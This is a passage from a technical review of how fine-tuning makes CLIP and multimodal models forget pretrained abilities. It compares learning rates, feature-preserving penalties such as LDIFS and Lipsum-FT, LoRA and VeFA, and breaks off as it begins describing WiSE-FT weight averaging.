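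They blame a cold start. Public checkpoints usually contain the model's weights but not the optimiser's running averages, so training resumes with poor gradient estimates. In their analysis, the number of steps needed to reach a given precision grows with the sum of the starting loss's distance from its minimum and the error in the starting estimates. A well-pretrained model starts close to that minimum, so the error in the estimates matters more.

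The proposed remedy is a warm-up stage that runs through training data with the weights frozen and fills in the running averages before the first update. Together with a new training loss, it raised the accuracy of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, by up to 2.5% on ImageNet and its shifted versions. The result doesn't show how much the warm-up contributed by itself. The analysis also relies on the fact that small batches give biased gradients with contrastive losses, so it may not explain damage from ordinary fine-tuning on class labels.

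### Whether a small learning rate is enough

In *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that forgetting in multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which take images as well as text, mostly results from aggressive training settings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B for about 80,000 steps to pick the right ImageNet class from four options. They tested it on benchmarks whose questions and kinds of image differed from those used in training.

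| Part trained | Learning rate | Accuracy on ImageNet questions | Change on the other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, all weights | $10^{-5}$ | 91.56% | −33.6 pp |
| Language model, all weights | $10^{-6}$ | 91.37% | −1.5 pp |
| Language model, LoRA | $10^{-4}$ | 91.08% | −3.0 pp |
| Image encoder, all weights | $10^{-5}$ | 91.08% | −2.8 pp |
| Image encoder, all weights | $10^{-6}$ | 90.96% | +0.5 pp |

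When the whole language model was trained, a learning rate ten times lower removed almost all the forgetting and lowered the task score by 0.19 pp. On a microscopy dataset that was new to the model, training at the low rate raised accuracy from 18% to 84%, while scores on the other benchmarks fell by only 0.6 pp.

The lower learning rate didn't stop the model from learning to classify ImageNet photographs whatever the question. On ImageWikiQA, a set of factual questions about the objects in those photographs, accuracy fell from 53.4% to 43.0%. When Li and colleagues added the object's class name as a wrong option, accuracy fell to 5.6%, because the model usually chose the name. Mixing varied instructions into the training data largely fixed this, but lowered the score on the ImageNet task by about 1 pp.

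The main objection to a low learning rate is that it can stop a model from learning the new task. Prashant and colleagues tested this on text-only models that had to learn facts about invented authors. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning reached 83.5% accuracy on the new facts and lost 9.6 pp on average across four general benchmarks. A small fixed rate reduced that loss to 1.5 pp, but accuracy on the new facts rose only from 53.5% to 65.8%. Llama-3-8B showed a similar trade-off, with accuracy on the new facts of 69.5% at the small rate and 83.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

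They propose changing the rate during training instead. If $L$ is the loss on the current batch, one SGD step raises the loss on old tasks by at most

$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L}+C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The reasoning has two parts. For a small step, the change in the old loss is at most proportional to the step's length, which is the learning rate times the size of the gradient. For cross-entropy, the size of the gradient is at most a constant times $\sqrt{L}$. Batches with a high loss can therefore do the most damage, which fits Ren and colleagues' account of large errors causing large feature changes.

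The schedule keeps $\eta\sqrt{L}$ roughly constant, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. In practice, it uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate. Qwen3-4B then reached 83.3% on the new facts with no average drop on the general benchmarks, and Llama-3-8B reached 84.3% with a drop of 1.2 percentage points. The bound is only an upper limit and assumes SGD, while the experiments used AdamW. The experiments also don't show whether the schedule would protect CLIP.

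The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. The invented-author dataset has about 3,600 training questions, so five epochs amount to at most about 1,100 updates, whereas Li and colleagues' low-rate model had about 80,000 on ImageNet. With more training, a model with a small learning rate might therefore have learned the new facts, although it would also have had more time to forget.

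A small learning rate does not always prevent severe forgetting in CLIP. In the matched-rate study, full fine-tuning on Pets reduced zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60.2% to an average of 8.5% across four learning rates. Given that average and the 5.0% left by one of the rates, no rate could have left more than 29.2%, which is less than half the original accuracy. This includes $10^{-6}$, the rate that protected Qwen2.5-VL. The CLIP runs lasted 30 epochs, so shorter training might have preserved more accuracy.

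Aggressive settings therefore explain most of the largest collapses, such as the 38-point loss in ImageNet-RIB and the 34-point loss in Qwen2.5-VL, but not all forgetting. Mukhoti and colleagues used AdamW with a modest learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and full fine-tuning still lowered average probe accuracy on other tasks by 1 to 11 percentage points. Methods designed to prevent forgetting need to be compared with a carefully tuned baseline that uses a low learning rate. These methods include *Model-Dowser* (2026), which treats forgetting as a serious problem in multimodal models and estimates which weights matter most to their outputs.

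The loss in target accuracy from a low learning rate depends on how much the model has to learn and how long it trains. In Xia's EuroSAT sweep, full fine-tuning at $10^{-6}$ reached 98.9%, only 0.45 pp below the accuracy at the best rate. The highest safe rate probably also depends on the pretrained model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) and the experiments of Springer and colleagues both link longer pretraining of language models to greater forgetting. If the same is true of vision models, a rate that suits one CLIP checkpoint could be too high for another with the same architecture.

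## Training objectives that keep the model close to its pretrained behaviour

A low learning rate keeps a model near its pretrained state indirectly, by making every step small. The more direct way is to add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the fine-tuning images, $R$ grows as the model departs from its pretrained version, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that departure is penalised. $R$ can measure the change in the weights, in the features, or in how well the images match text. In published tests, penalties on features have removed most of the concept forgetting and much of the drop in accuracy on shifted data, but the methods were not all tuned equally.

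### Penalties on weights and on features

L2-SP, which Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed in 2018, penalises the squared distance from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

$$R_{\text{L2-SP}} = \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

It resembles weight decay, but pulls the parameters towards their pretrained values instead of zero. In the version Mukhoti and colleagues tested, $\theta$ covers only the image encoder, so the head can change freely.

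Distance between weights is a rough guide to behaviour, since two networks with very different weights can compute the same features. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore proposed LDIFS, which penalises the change in the features themselves:

$$R_{\text{LDIFS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Phi_\theta(x_i)-\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The $x_i$ include only the fine-tuning images. For CLIP ViT-B/32, $\Phi$ concatenates the outputs from five points inside the network, each scaled to length 1, into a vector of 192,000 numbers. Training requires a frozen copy of the pretrained encoder to compute $\Phi_{\theta_0}$, but the finished model is no larger than before.

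The table compares the methods on the ten fine-tuning tasks used to measure how much CLIP forgets. In this comparison, L2-SP and LDIFS start from a trained probe, as LP-FT does. FLYP, in the last row, changes the task loss instead of adding a penalty. ΔLP is in percentage points.

| Method | EuroSAT accuracy | ΔLP after EuroSAT | ΔLP after SVHN | Accuracy, mean of ten tasks | ΔLP, mean of ten tasks |
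|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 98.76% | −5.72 | −11.12 | 91.9% | −4.4 |
| LP-FT | 98.87% | −3.75 | −8.73 | 91.6% | −2.6 |
| L2-SP | 98.20% | −0.85 | −2.11 | 90.7% | +0.3 |
| LDIFS | 98.22% | +1.32 | −0.29 | 91.7% | +0.9 |
| FLYP | 98.65% | −6.70 | −10.74 | 92.2% | −5.1 |

On EuroSAT, LDIFS lowered task accuracy by about half a point and eliminated an average loss of almost 6 points on other tasks. Accuracy on those tasks instead rose by an average of 1.32 points, or about 1.1 without the 3.03-point gain on house numbers. These are single runs, so the small gains may not be real, but eliminating the loss is much too large a change to be noise.

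L2-SP also prevented most of the forgetting, but with a larger loss of accuracy on the fine-tuning task. It reached 95.0% on traffic signs, compared with 98.5% for full fine-tuning. It also depended more on the starting head than LDIFS did. When a zero-shot head replaced the trained probe, mean ΔLP fell to −1.6 for L2-SP but only to +0.5 for LDIFS.

LDIFS also preserved zero-shot accuracy, although its loss does not use the text encoder. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, average zero-shot accuracy on the eight other tasks fell by 13.9 points with full fine-tuning and rose by 2.0 with LDIFS. This is unsurprising, because the text embeddings do not change and the image features change very little. Even with LDIFS, though, zero-shot accuracy on car models fell by 4.0 points.

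The benefit extends to other pretrained models, though sometimes only partly. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-B/16 version of MAE on ImageNet, the model's forgetting was 4.4 points with LP-FT and 0.9 with LDIFS.

The comparison with L2-SP may make LDIFS look better than it is. Mukhoti and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$ for LDIFS on validation images from the fine-tuning task, and chose 10 for every dataset. They report no such search for L2-SP. L2-SP's low accuracy on traffic signs suggests that its penalty was too strong there, and a weaker one might have given a better balance.

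### Why a penalty on satellite images protects other images

It seems odd that holding features in place on satellite images should help a model recognise cars. The linear model of feature distortion offers an explanation. In that model, fine-tuning cannot change features in directions perpendicular to the training inputs. Let $D$ be the total change in the extractor matrix $B$, and split a new image $u$ into a part $u_S$ inside the span of the training inputs and a part $u_\perp$ perpendicular to it. Its features change by

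$$Du = Du_S + Du_\perp = Du_S$$

The part $u_S$ is a combination of training inputs. If the penalty forces $Dx_i$ to be zero for every training input, $Du_S$ is zero too, and the features of every possible image do not change. In practice the penalty only makes $Dx_i$ small, so the model can still learn to some extent.

This argument holds exactly only for a single linear layer trained with plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales the step for each weight separately, so its updates can leave the span. The measurements are still consistent with the argument. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied LDIFS to EuroSAT images alone, features on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs also stayed closer to their pretrained values than under any other method they tried.

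In a deep network, a penalty on the last layer alone can fail to prevent changes that affect other tasks, which may explain why LDIFS uses several layers. Suppose a final feature is the sum of two hidden units, and satellite images activate both equally while cars activate only the first. Fine-tuning on satellite images could strengthen the first unit and weaken the second by the same amount. The final feature would then stay the same for satellite images but change for cars. A last-layer penalty computed on the satellite images would not increase, but a penalty on the hidden units would. When Mukhoti and colleagues restricted LDIFS to the last layer on EuroSAT, it protected the other tasks much less well, and the earlier features drifted.

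### FLYP

In 2022, Goyal and colleagues introduced FLYP ("Finetune Like You Pretrain"). It pairs each training image with a caption containing its class name and continues training both of CLIP's encoders with the contrastive loss from pretraining. This keeps the form of the objective while allowing the weights and features to change.

FLYP does better than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data, but the gain varies a lot. In results that *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* quotes from an earlier paper, CLIP ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on ImageNet averaged 65.2% accuracy on ImageNet-V2, R, A and Sketch with full fine-tuning and 72.8% with FLYP. The gain was only 1.5 percentage points for the smaller ViT-B/16, and there was none on FMoW's satellite images.

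Part of FLYP's 7.6-point gain comes from a weak baseline. *Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) reports an average of 68.6% on the same four test sets after fully fine-tuning the same ViT-L/14 network on ImageNet. Against that baseline, FLYP's gain is about 4 points.

The advantage disappears on unrelated tasks. Mukhoti and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, and average probe accuracy on five other tasks fell by 2.40 points with FLYP and 2.33 with full fine-tuning. On ViT-B/32, FLYP caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning for seven of the ten fine-tuning tasks, and the two were almost equally bad after fine-tuning on house numbers. A method can therefore make a model considerably more robust on the task it was fine-tuned for without preserving any more of its features for other tasks.

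FLYP may forget because its fine-tuning captions are too narrow. When the fine-tuning data are house numbers, the captions name only ten digits, so the training signal is as narrow as with ordinary labels. The loss has the same form as in pretraining but lacks the 400 million varied captions that made it useful. A variant of FLYP that replaced the contrastive loss with cross-entropy forgot less on nine of the ten tasks, which also suggests that the contrastive form gives little protection by itself.

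Training the text encoder adds another risk, because the embeddings of unrelated class names can drift too. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with FLYP, which trains both encoders, lowered zero-shot accuracy on car models by 58.0 points, from roughly 60%. Full fine-tuning of the image encoder alone lowered it by 46.1 points.

Fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with FLYP reduced its average zero-shot accuracy on four other datasets less than full fine-tuning did, from 86.7% to 85.0% rather than 83.1%. But the four datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and STL-10, contain everyday objects and animals and overlap heavily with ImageNet, so these results are little evidence of how the model would perform on digits or satellite images.

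### Distillation from the frozen model

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. In this setting the teacher is the original CLIP, frozen, and the student is the copy undergoing fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues built ZSCL (2023) on this idea, for models that learn several tasks in a row. Unlike LDIFS, ZSCL uses reference images from outside the fine-tuning task. For a reference image $x$ and a set of reference texts $t_j$, its image-side loss is

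$$R_{\text{distil}} = -\sum_j \bar p_j(x)\,\log p_j(x)$$

where $\bar p_j(x)$ is the probability that the frozen model gives to text $j$ and $p_j(x)$ is the current model's. The images need no labels, because the frozen model supplies the targets. What the loss holds in place is the match between images and text, so the features may move as long as the probabilities stay the same.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared ZSCL with LDIFS on three sequences of three tasks. Each sequence began with house numbers, continued with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or car models, and ended with RESISC45's satellite images. The table gives ΔLP on six datasets that were not in the sequence, measured against the best earlier model in the sequence. Joint training means retraining on the images of every task so far.

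| Middle task | Full fine-tuning | Joint training | ZSCL | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −5.08 | −4.74 | −2.80 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | −4.65 | −4.67 | −3.11 | −0.37 | −0.23 |
| Stanford Cars | −4.93 | −4.95 | −2.80 | −1.67 | +0.23 |

ZSCL reduced forgetting by between a third and a half, less than either penalty that used only the fine-tuning images. This is surprising because ZSCL's reference images should cover more of the model's pretrained knowledge. The choice of measure may partly explain this. ZSCL protects the match between images and text, which ΔLP does not measure, so zero-shot accuracy would be a fairer test.

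Joint training kept accuracy on house numbers within 0.25 points of its best level but did not help on the six outside datasets. Replaying old images protects the tasks those images belong to, but it does not replace preserving the pretrained features. Andreassen and colleagues' replay experiment suggested the same for robustness.

### Random text, and a challenge to the distortion theory

Nam and colleagues first tested whether feature distortion explains what CLIP loses when fine-tuned. The theory predicts that fine-tuning moves the features of the task's own images more than those of shifted images. They fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP on DomainNet's photographs and found that features moved further on the paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches than on the photographs. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, they found no clear difference in how far features moved between ordinary and shifted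 images.

Their results for LP-FT are even harder to reconcile with the theory. LP-FT reduced the movement of the features, but it was less accurate on shifted data than full fine-tuning from the zero-shot head for every network and both datasets. On DomainNet with ViT-B/16, LP-FT averaged 46.0% and full fine-tuning from the zero-shot head averaged 54.7%. Even starting from a head of zeros, the theory's worst case, gave 53.0%.

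This does not refute the mechanism in the linear model, because distance is an incomplete test of distortion. Kumar and colleagues had also already found more movement on shifted images in FMoW. But it shows that a well-fitted head is not enough for CLIP. On the same DomainNet styles, a linear probe on the frozen features averaged 47.5%, while the zero-shot head averaged 58.3%. Wortsman and colleagues' linear head also lost accuracy on shifted images, and LP-FT starts from such a head.

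The remedy in *Lipsum-FT* is to protect the connection between images and text. During training, the method generates $M$ meaningless texts by drawing random tokens from CLIP's vocabulary. It then penalises any change in how strongly each image matches each text:

$$R_{\text{Lipsum}} = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(g_m^\top f_\theta(x)-g_m^\top f_{\theta_0}(x)\big)^2$$

where $g_m$ is the frozen text encoder's embedding of random text $m$ and $f_\theta(x)$ is the image's feature vector. Writing $\Delta$ for the change in the features, the penalty equals

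$$\frac12\,\Delta^\top\Big(\frac1M\sum_m g_m g_m^\top\Big)\Delta$$

The penalty is therefore a squared distance in feature space, like LDIFS on the last layer, but weighted by the directions that text embeddings occupy. A feature change at right angles to all of these directions is not penalised. The texts can be meaningless because they serve only to sample the directions.

The table gives results for ViT-B/16, and each average covers four shifted sets. CAR-FT, an earlier method, uses fixed captions about context to preserve the model's predictions about what kind of picture an image is. "Distillation" trains the model to match the frozen model's class predictions on the fine-tuning images.

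| Method | ImageNet | Shifted ImageNet sets | DomainNet photographs | Other DomainNet styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2% | 59.3% | 82.5% | 58.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.8% | 57.1% | 88.5% | 54.7% |
| L2-SP | 82.9% | 57.3% | 88.6% | 55.4% |
| Distillation | 83.1% | 59.6% | 88.6% | 56.3% |
| CAR-FT | 83.2% | 59.4% | 88.9% | 56.7% |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3% | 62.7% | 89.0% | 59.1% |

Lipsum-FT was 5.6 points more accurate than full fine-tuning on the shifted ImageNet sets and slightly more accurate on ImageNet itself. It was still less accurate than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-A, at 49.9% against 52.1%. Its confidence was also more reliable, with calibration error on ImageNet-Sketch falling from 15.9% to 8.8%, though plain distillation did marginally better at 8.3%.

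Most of the improvement over CAR-FT comes from using random text. On DomainNet's infographics, CAR-FT scored 43.3%. Changing only its loss to a squared error raised the score to 44.5%, replacing only its captions with random text raised it to 45.8%, and making both changes raised it to 46.0%.

L2-SP had almost no effect here, although it prevented most of the forgetting of other tasks in the ten-task comparison. Nam and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, so a lack of tuning does not explain the result. The penalty they chose was probably much weaker in effect than the one Mukhoti and colleagues used, because it left ImageNet accuracy unchanged, while the other lowered it by 1.3 points relative to LP-FT. The two results may differ more because of penalty strength than because of a difference between the two losses.

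### Keeping neighbours together

LDIFS penalises changes to each image's features. In *Proxy-FDA*, Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is stricter than necessary, and that the model mainly needs to preserve which images resemble each other. For example, a white French bulldog and a white miniature poodle are close together in CLIP's features because of their colour. Training on dog-breed labels does nothing to preserve this similarity, but it may be useful for recognising something else.

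For each image in a batch, the method finds the $K$ nearest neighbours according to the frozen model. The loss then pulls those images together in the current model's features and pushes the others away:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\log\Big(1+e^{\,w_{ij}\left(b-\cos(x_i,x_j)/\tau\right)}\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the batch size, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are current features, and $\tau$ and $b$ are learned constants. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the pretrained cosine similarity of the two images if they were neighbours, and the negative of that similarity if they were not. A batch holds four images from each of 16 classes, chosen to resemble one another. $K$ is larger than four so that a neighbourhood usually spans more than one class.

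The "proxies" are synthetic features meant to stand in for images that a small dataset lacks. A small network with 23,600 weights makes them by mixing the real features in the batch, which raises the effective batch size from 64 to about 90.

On the ten tasks, Huang and colleagues report a mean ΔLP of +1.54 and a mean accuracy of 91.8%, compared with +0.86 and 91.7% for LDIFS. The average ΔLP was positive after every task, including house numbers (+0.92). Most of the improvement came from the neighbour loss, which reached a mean ΔLP of +1.39 without proxies. Using the neighbour loss without proxies adds 7% to the fine-tuning time, while the full method adds 17%.

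During fine-tuning on EuroSAT, their model's features moved further from the pretrained ones than LDIFS's did, yet their model forgot less, which supports their criticism of LDIFS. The way the features clustered predicted forgetting better than the distance each had moved.

The accuracy comparison is less convincing. The baseline figures are identical to those of Mukhoti and colleagues, who used one value of $\lambda$ for LDIFS on all ten tasks. Huang and colleagues tuned both $\lambda$ and $K$ for each dataset and built their batches differently. Any of these differences could explain the 0.7-point advantage.

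Another limitation is that the loss depends only on the angles between image features. Like CKA, it would not change if all the features rotated together, even if that broke their match with CLIP's text embeddings. ΔLP cannot detect this either. Nothing in the loss prevents such a rotation in the ten-task experiments, which fine-tuned the image encoder from a trained probe.

Few-shot experiments with Proxy-FDA test recognition from class names using CoOp, a method that learns the wording of the caption as a set of vectors. With 16 training images per class, CoOp lowered accuracy by an average of 11.0 points across 11 datasets on classes left out of training. Adding Proxy-FDA reduced the drop to 0.6 points.

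### Penalising new concepts

SAE-FT, a sparse-autoencoder method from May 2026, is designed to control which concepts change during fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the dictionary has 2,048 directions, of which 16 are active for each image. Many of the dictionary's directions correspond to something recognisable, such as a ladder or red paint.

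The autoencoder learns its dictionary from the pretrained model's features and then stays frozen. Let $r$ be an image's features, $s$ its dictionary activations and $W_d$ the matrix of dictionary directions, with $\Delta$ marking the change since pretraining. The penalty is

$$R_{\text{SAE}} = \lambda_1\lVert\Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}(1-m_k)\,|s_k|$$

where $p$ is the size of the dictionary and $m_k$ is 1 if direction $k$ was active for this image before fine-tuning and 0 if it was not. The first term discourages changes that the dictionary cannot express. The second discourages new concepts, while old ones can grow or shrink freely. In one example, the pretrained model mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. After fine-tuning, the "pirate ship" direction had overtaken the "schooner" direction, which was still active.

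*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* includes a control that uses a plain squared penalty on the change in the final features, which is LDIFS restricted to the last layer. The first three columns below are for ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the last two are for models fine-tuned on the dataset named.

| Method | ImageNet | Four shifted sets | Zero-shot, four other datasets | iWildCam, OOD (F1 score) | FMoW, worst OOD group |
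|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% | 86.7% | 11.0 | 18.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 83.1% | 35.6 | 40.2% |
| Plain feature penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 34.7 | 42.8% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 87.8% | 38.1 | 42.8% |

The plain penalty provides nearly all the benefit. SAE-FT is clearly ahead only on the iWildCam wildlife photographs, where its results had a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs. The case for SAE-FT is stronger on interpretability, because it kept 78% of the dictionary directions that had been active for an image, compared with 67% for the plain penalty and 19% for full fine-tuning.

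A last-layer penalty failed to protect other tasks after fine-tuning on EuroSAT, but after fine-tuning on ImageNet it left zero-shot accuracy on four other datasets slightly above the pretrained level. A likely reason is that ImageNet has more than a million varied photographs, which leave earlier layers far fewer ways to change without affecting the final features than EuroSAT's satellite images do. The four datasets also resemble ImageNet, so testing on them would not reveal damage to more distant tasks.

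SAE-FT takes about 5% more computing time than ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, mostly to store the pretrained features and train the autoencoder. Both penalties use nearly 600 MB of extra GPU memory for the frozen encoder. SAE-FT is also sensitive to the autoencoder's design. Increasing the number of active directions from 16 to 32, with the other settings unchanged, reduced accuracy on ImageNet-R from 78.5% to 72.0%.

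### Unequal tuning

The main tables of these papers lack a baseline with a low learning rate. Mukhoti and colleagues used a peak rate of $10^{-5}$ for every method, and Nam and colleagues' standard runs and the SAE-FT experiments used the same rate. In their own sweeps, Nam and colleagues saw the same trade-off as Wortsman and colleagues when they raised the learning rate or trained for longer. Any method that moves the model less might therefore give some of the benefit credited to the penalties.

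As with the learning rate, validation images from the fine-tuning task cannot show which penalty strength works best on other data. As the overall strength of SAE-FT's penalty rose from 50 to 90, ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%, while average accuracy on the shifted sets rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. Someone choosing by ImageNet accuracy would pick the weakest of these penalties.

A lower learning rate is unlikely to explain the largest effects. CLIP's features work poorly for reading house numbers, so the model has to change substantially to learn the task, yet LDIFS reached 97.0% on it with almost no average loss on other tasks. A fair test of the smaller differences between penalties would vary the learning rate and penalty strength for every method and compare forgetting at equal task accuracy.

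## Updating fewer weights and averaging with the pretrained model

Two methods are simpler than penalising changes to the network. One trains only a small part of it. The other fine-tunes all of it, then undoes some of the change by averaging the new weights with the pretrained ones. On shifted ImageNet data, the averaged model has outperformed both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. Results for LoRA, the best-known method for training few weights, conflict sharply.

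### How LoRA works

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation for language models. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, which are the only ones that learn:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $p \times q$ matrix, then $B$ is $p \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times q$, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 8. Together, $B$ and $A$ contain $r(p+q)$ weights. For a 768 by 768 matrix at rank 8, that is 12,288 trained weights instead of 589,824, or about 2%.

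Users often apply LoRA only to the query and value matrices in each block of a transformer. The query matrix helps determine which other patches of the image a patch draws on, and the value matrix determines what it takes from them. A ViT-B network has 12 blocks, so LoRA trains 24 pairs of small matrices, one pair for each query or value matrix. Together these pairs contain about 295,000 weights, out of roughly 88 million.

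The main attraction is that training takes less memory, because AdamW keeps running averages only for the trained weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the memory these averages take up as a key motive for LoRA. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

A low rank restricts the kind of change an update can make to the weights, but not the size of that change. Suppose $W_0$ is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, $B$ is the column $(0, 10)$ and $A$ is the row $(1, 0)$. The update $BA$ has rank 1, but it changes the output for the input $(1, 0)$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 10)$. LoRA can therefore damage a model badly if the training steps are too large.

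### Conflicting results for LoRA

Xia found that LoRA kept far more of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy than full fine-tuning did. Hwang and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet-RIB for CLIP ViT-B/16 with a zero-shot head, but their results matched Xia's when the network had a trained ImageNet head.

| | Xia, EuroSAT | ImageNet-RIB, zero-shot head | ImageNet-RIB, trained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B, then ImageNet |
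| LoRA | Rank 8, query and value | Rank 8, query and value | Rank 8, query and value |
| Head | Trained classifier; text embeddings for the zero-shot tests | Text embeddings | Trained ImageNet classifier |
| Optimiser for LoRA | AdamW at $10^{-4}$ | SGD at $10^{-3}$ | SGD at $10^{-3}$ |
| Result with LoRA | 86.4% retention | −52.5 pp | −3.6 pp |
| Result with full fine-tuning | 41.2% retention | −37.4 pp | −38.1 pp |

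The rank and the adapted layers are the same in all three columns, so neither can explain the conflict. The choice of tests is also an unlikely explanation, because the LAION-2B model with a zero-shot head fell from an average accuracy of 53.5% to about 1%. That is a failed training run rather than ordinary forgetting, since guessing would score 0.1% on 1,000 classes and 0.5% on 200.

The other two ViT-B/16 models probably failed in the same way. The reported loss for OpenAI's model, 49.2 percentage points, is impossible because the model started at 48.8% accuracy. If the OpenAI and LAION-400M columns were swapped by mistake, both models also end at about 1%. Of the nine models that Hwang and colleagues tested with LoRA and a zero-shot head, seven did worse than with full fine-tuning and two did better.

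Hwang and colleagues note that LoRA with a trained head rarely learned the fine-tuning data. The ImageNet-1K model's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose only from 15.0% to 18.7% after LoRA training on those same images, while full fine-tuning reached 97.5%. LoRA's small loss of 3.6 pp on the LAION-2B model therefore partly reflects how little the model changed.

The most likely cause is the combination of SGD and the head. SGD's steps grow with the gradient, which depends on how the head scales its scores. CLIP normally multiplies cosine similarities by about 100, which would also multiply the gradients that reach the network. A learning rate of $10^{-3}$ could then be too high for a zero-shot head and too low for a trained one. AdamW largely cancels such differences in scale, and Xia also capped the size of the gradient. LoRA may be especially unstable here because the gradient for $B$ is proportional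 to $A$ and vice versa, so as one matrix grows, the other's steps do too.

This explanation is untested, because Hwang and colleagues repeated the benchmark with AdamW only for full fine-tuning. Running LoRA with AdamW at $10^{-4}$ on the same zero-shot models would show whether the conflict disappears. Until then, the failed runs are a reason to be careful with training settings, but only weak evidence against LoRA itself.

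### Which weights to train

Training fewer weights does not by itself reduce forgetting. Niss, Vogt-Lowell and Tsiligkaridis (2024) compared several partial updates of CLIP ViT-B/32 in *Quantified Task Misalignment to Inform PEFT*. One was BitFit, which trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its outputs. These are a tiny fraction of the network, but after fine-tuning on cars, traffic signs or house numbers, BitFit caused more forgetting on five other datasets than any other method, including full fine-tuning.

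LoRA showed no clear forgetting in the same experiments, but it had the lowest accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks and trained poorly on many of them. Niss and colleagues suspect that LoRA would have forgotten more if it had learned the tasks better. Their own method, A-CLIP, best balanced learning new tasks with retaining old abilities. It trains only the matrices that compute the attention layers' queries, keys and values. In a ViT-B image encoder, these hold about 21 million weights, roughly 70 times as many as LoRA trains. A-CLIP mostly kept CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on other tasks and improved on it for shifted ImageNet and satellite images. Niss and colleagues took several training settings from earlier work, so LoRA and BitFit might rank differently with better tuning.

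The position of the trained weights also matters. Xia tried training only the last of CLIP's 12 blocks on EuroSAT. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, this changed the encoder's weights more than full fine-tuning did at $3\times10^{-5}$, yet retention on CIFAR-100 was 83.8%, compared with 22.3% for full fine-tuning. At $10^{-5}$, training the last block gave 97.1% retention but only 88.6% on EuroSAT, compared with 95.2% for LoRA, which adjusts every block slightly.

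VeFA, a method from Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, trains even fewer weights than LoRA. It multiplies each input of a frozen matrix by its own learned factor:

$$W = W_0 + W_0\Lambda$$

$\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix that starts at zero, so a 768 by 768 layer needs only 768 trained numbers, a quarter of what LoRA needs at rank 2. VeFA is designed to avoid "intruder dimensions", output directions that the pretrained matrix hardly used. Suppose a pretrained layer has three outputs and the third is always zero. LoRA can add a signal to the third output, while VeFA can only strengthen or weaken the signals in the first two.

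Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 with either rank-2 LoRA or VeFA on each of seven datasets, using 16 images per class, then tested it on the others. LoRA lowered average accuracy on the other datasets in all seven runs, by 1.1 to 14.1 percentage points. The largest drop came after fine-tuning on EuroSAT, compared with a drop of 2.3 points for VeFA on the same dataset. Across the seven runs, accuracy on the other datasets fell by an average of 4.5 points with LoRA and 0.1 points with VeFA. VeFA was slightly more accurate on the fine-tuning tasks, at 89.5% compared with 88.3%.

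The results are stronger than the explanation. Large pretrained matrices usually have full rank, so strictly speaking they already use every output direction. Wang and colleagues get round this by counting only the directions that carry most of the matrix's total strength, which makes an intruder a matter of degree. Their linear analysis also gives the increase in the old loss as

$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Delta\Sigma_x\Delta^\top)$$

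where $\Delta$ is the change in the weights and $\Sigma_x$ describes the pretraining inputs. A change inside the old directions raises this quantity too. VeFA's advantage could come from making smaller changes as well as from avoiding new directions. In favour of their account, removing the intruding part of LoRA's updates often restored some of the lost accuracy on other tasks.

### WiSE-FT

In WiSE-FT, the method that Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2021, every weight may change during fine-tuning. The user fine-tunes as usual, then takes a weighted average of the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

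$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

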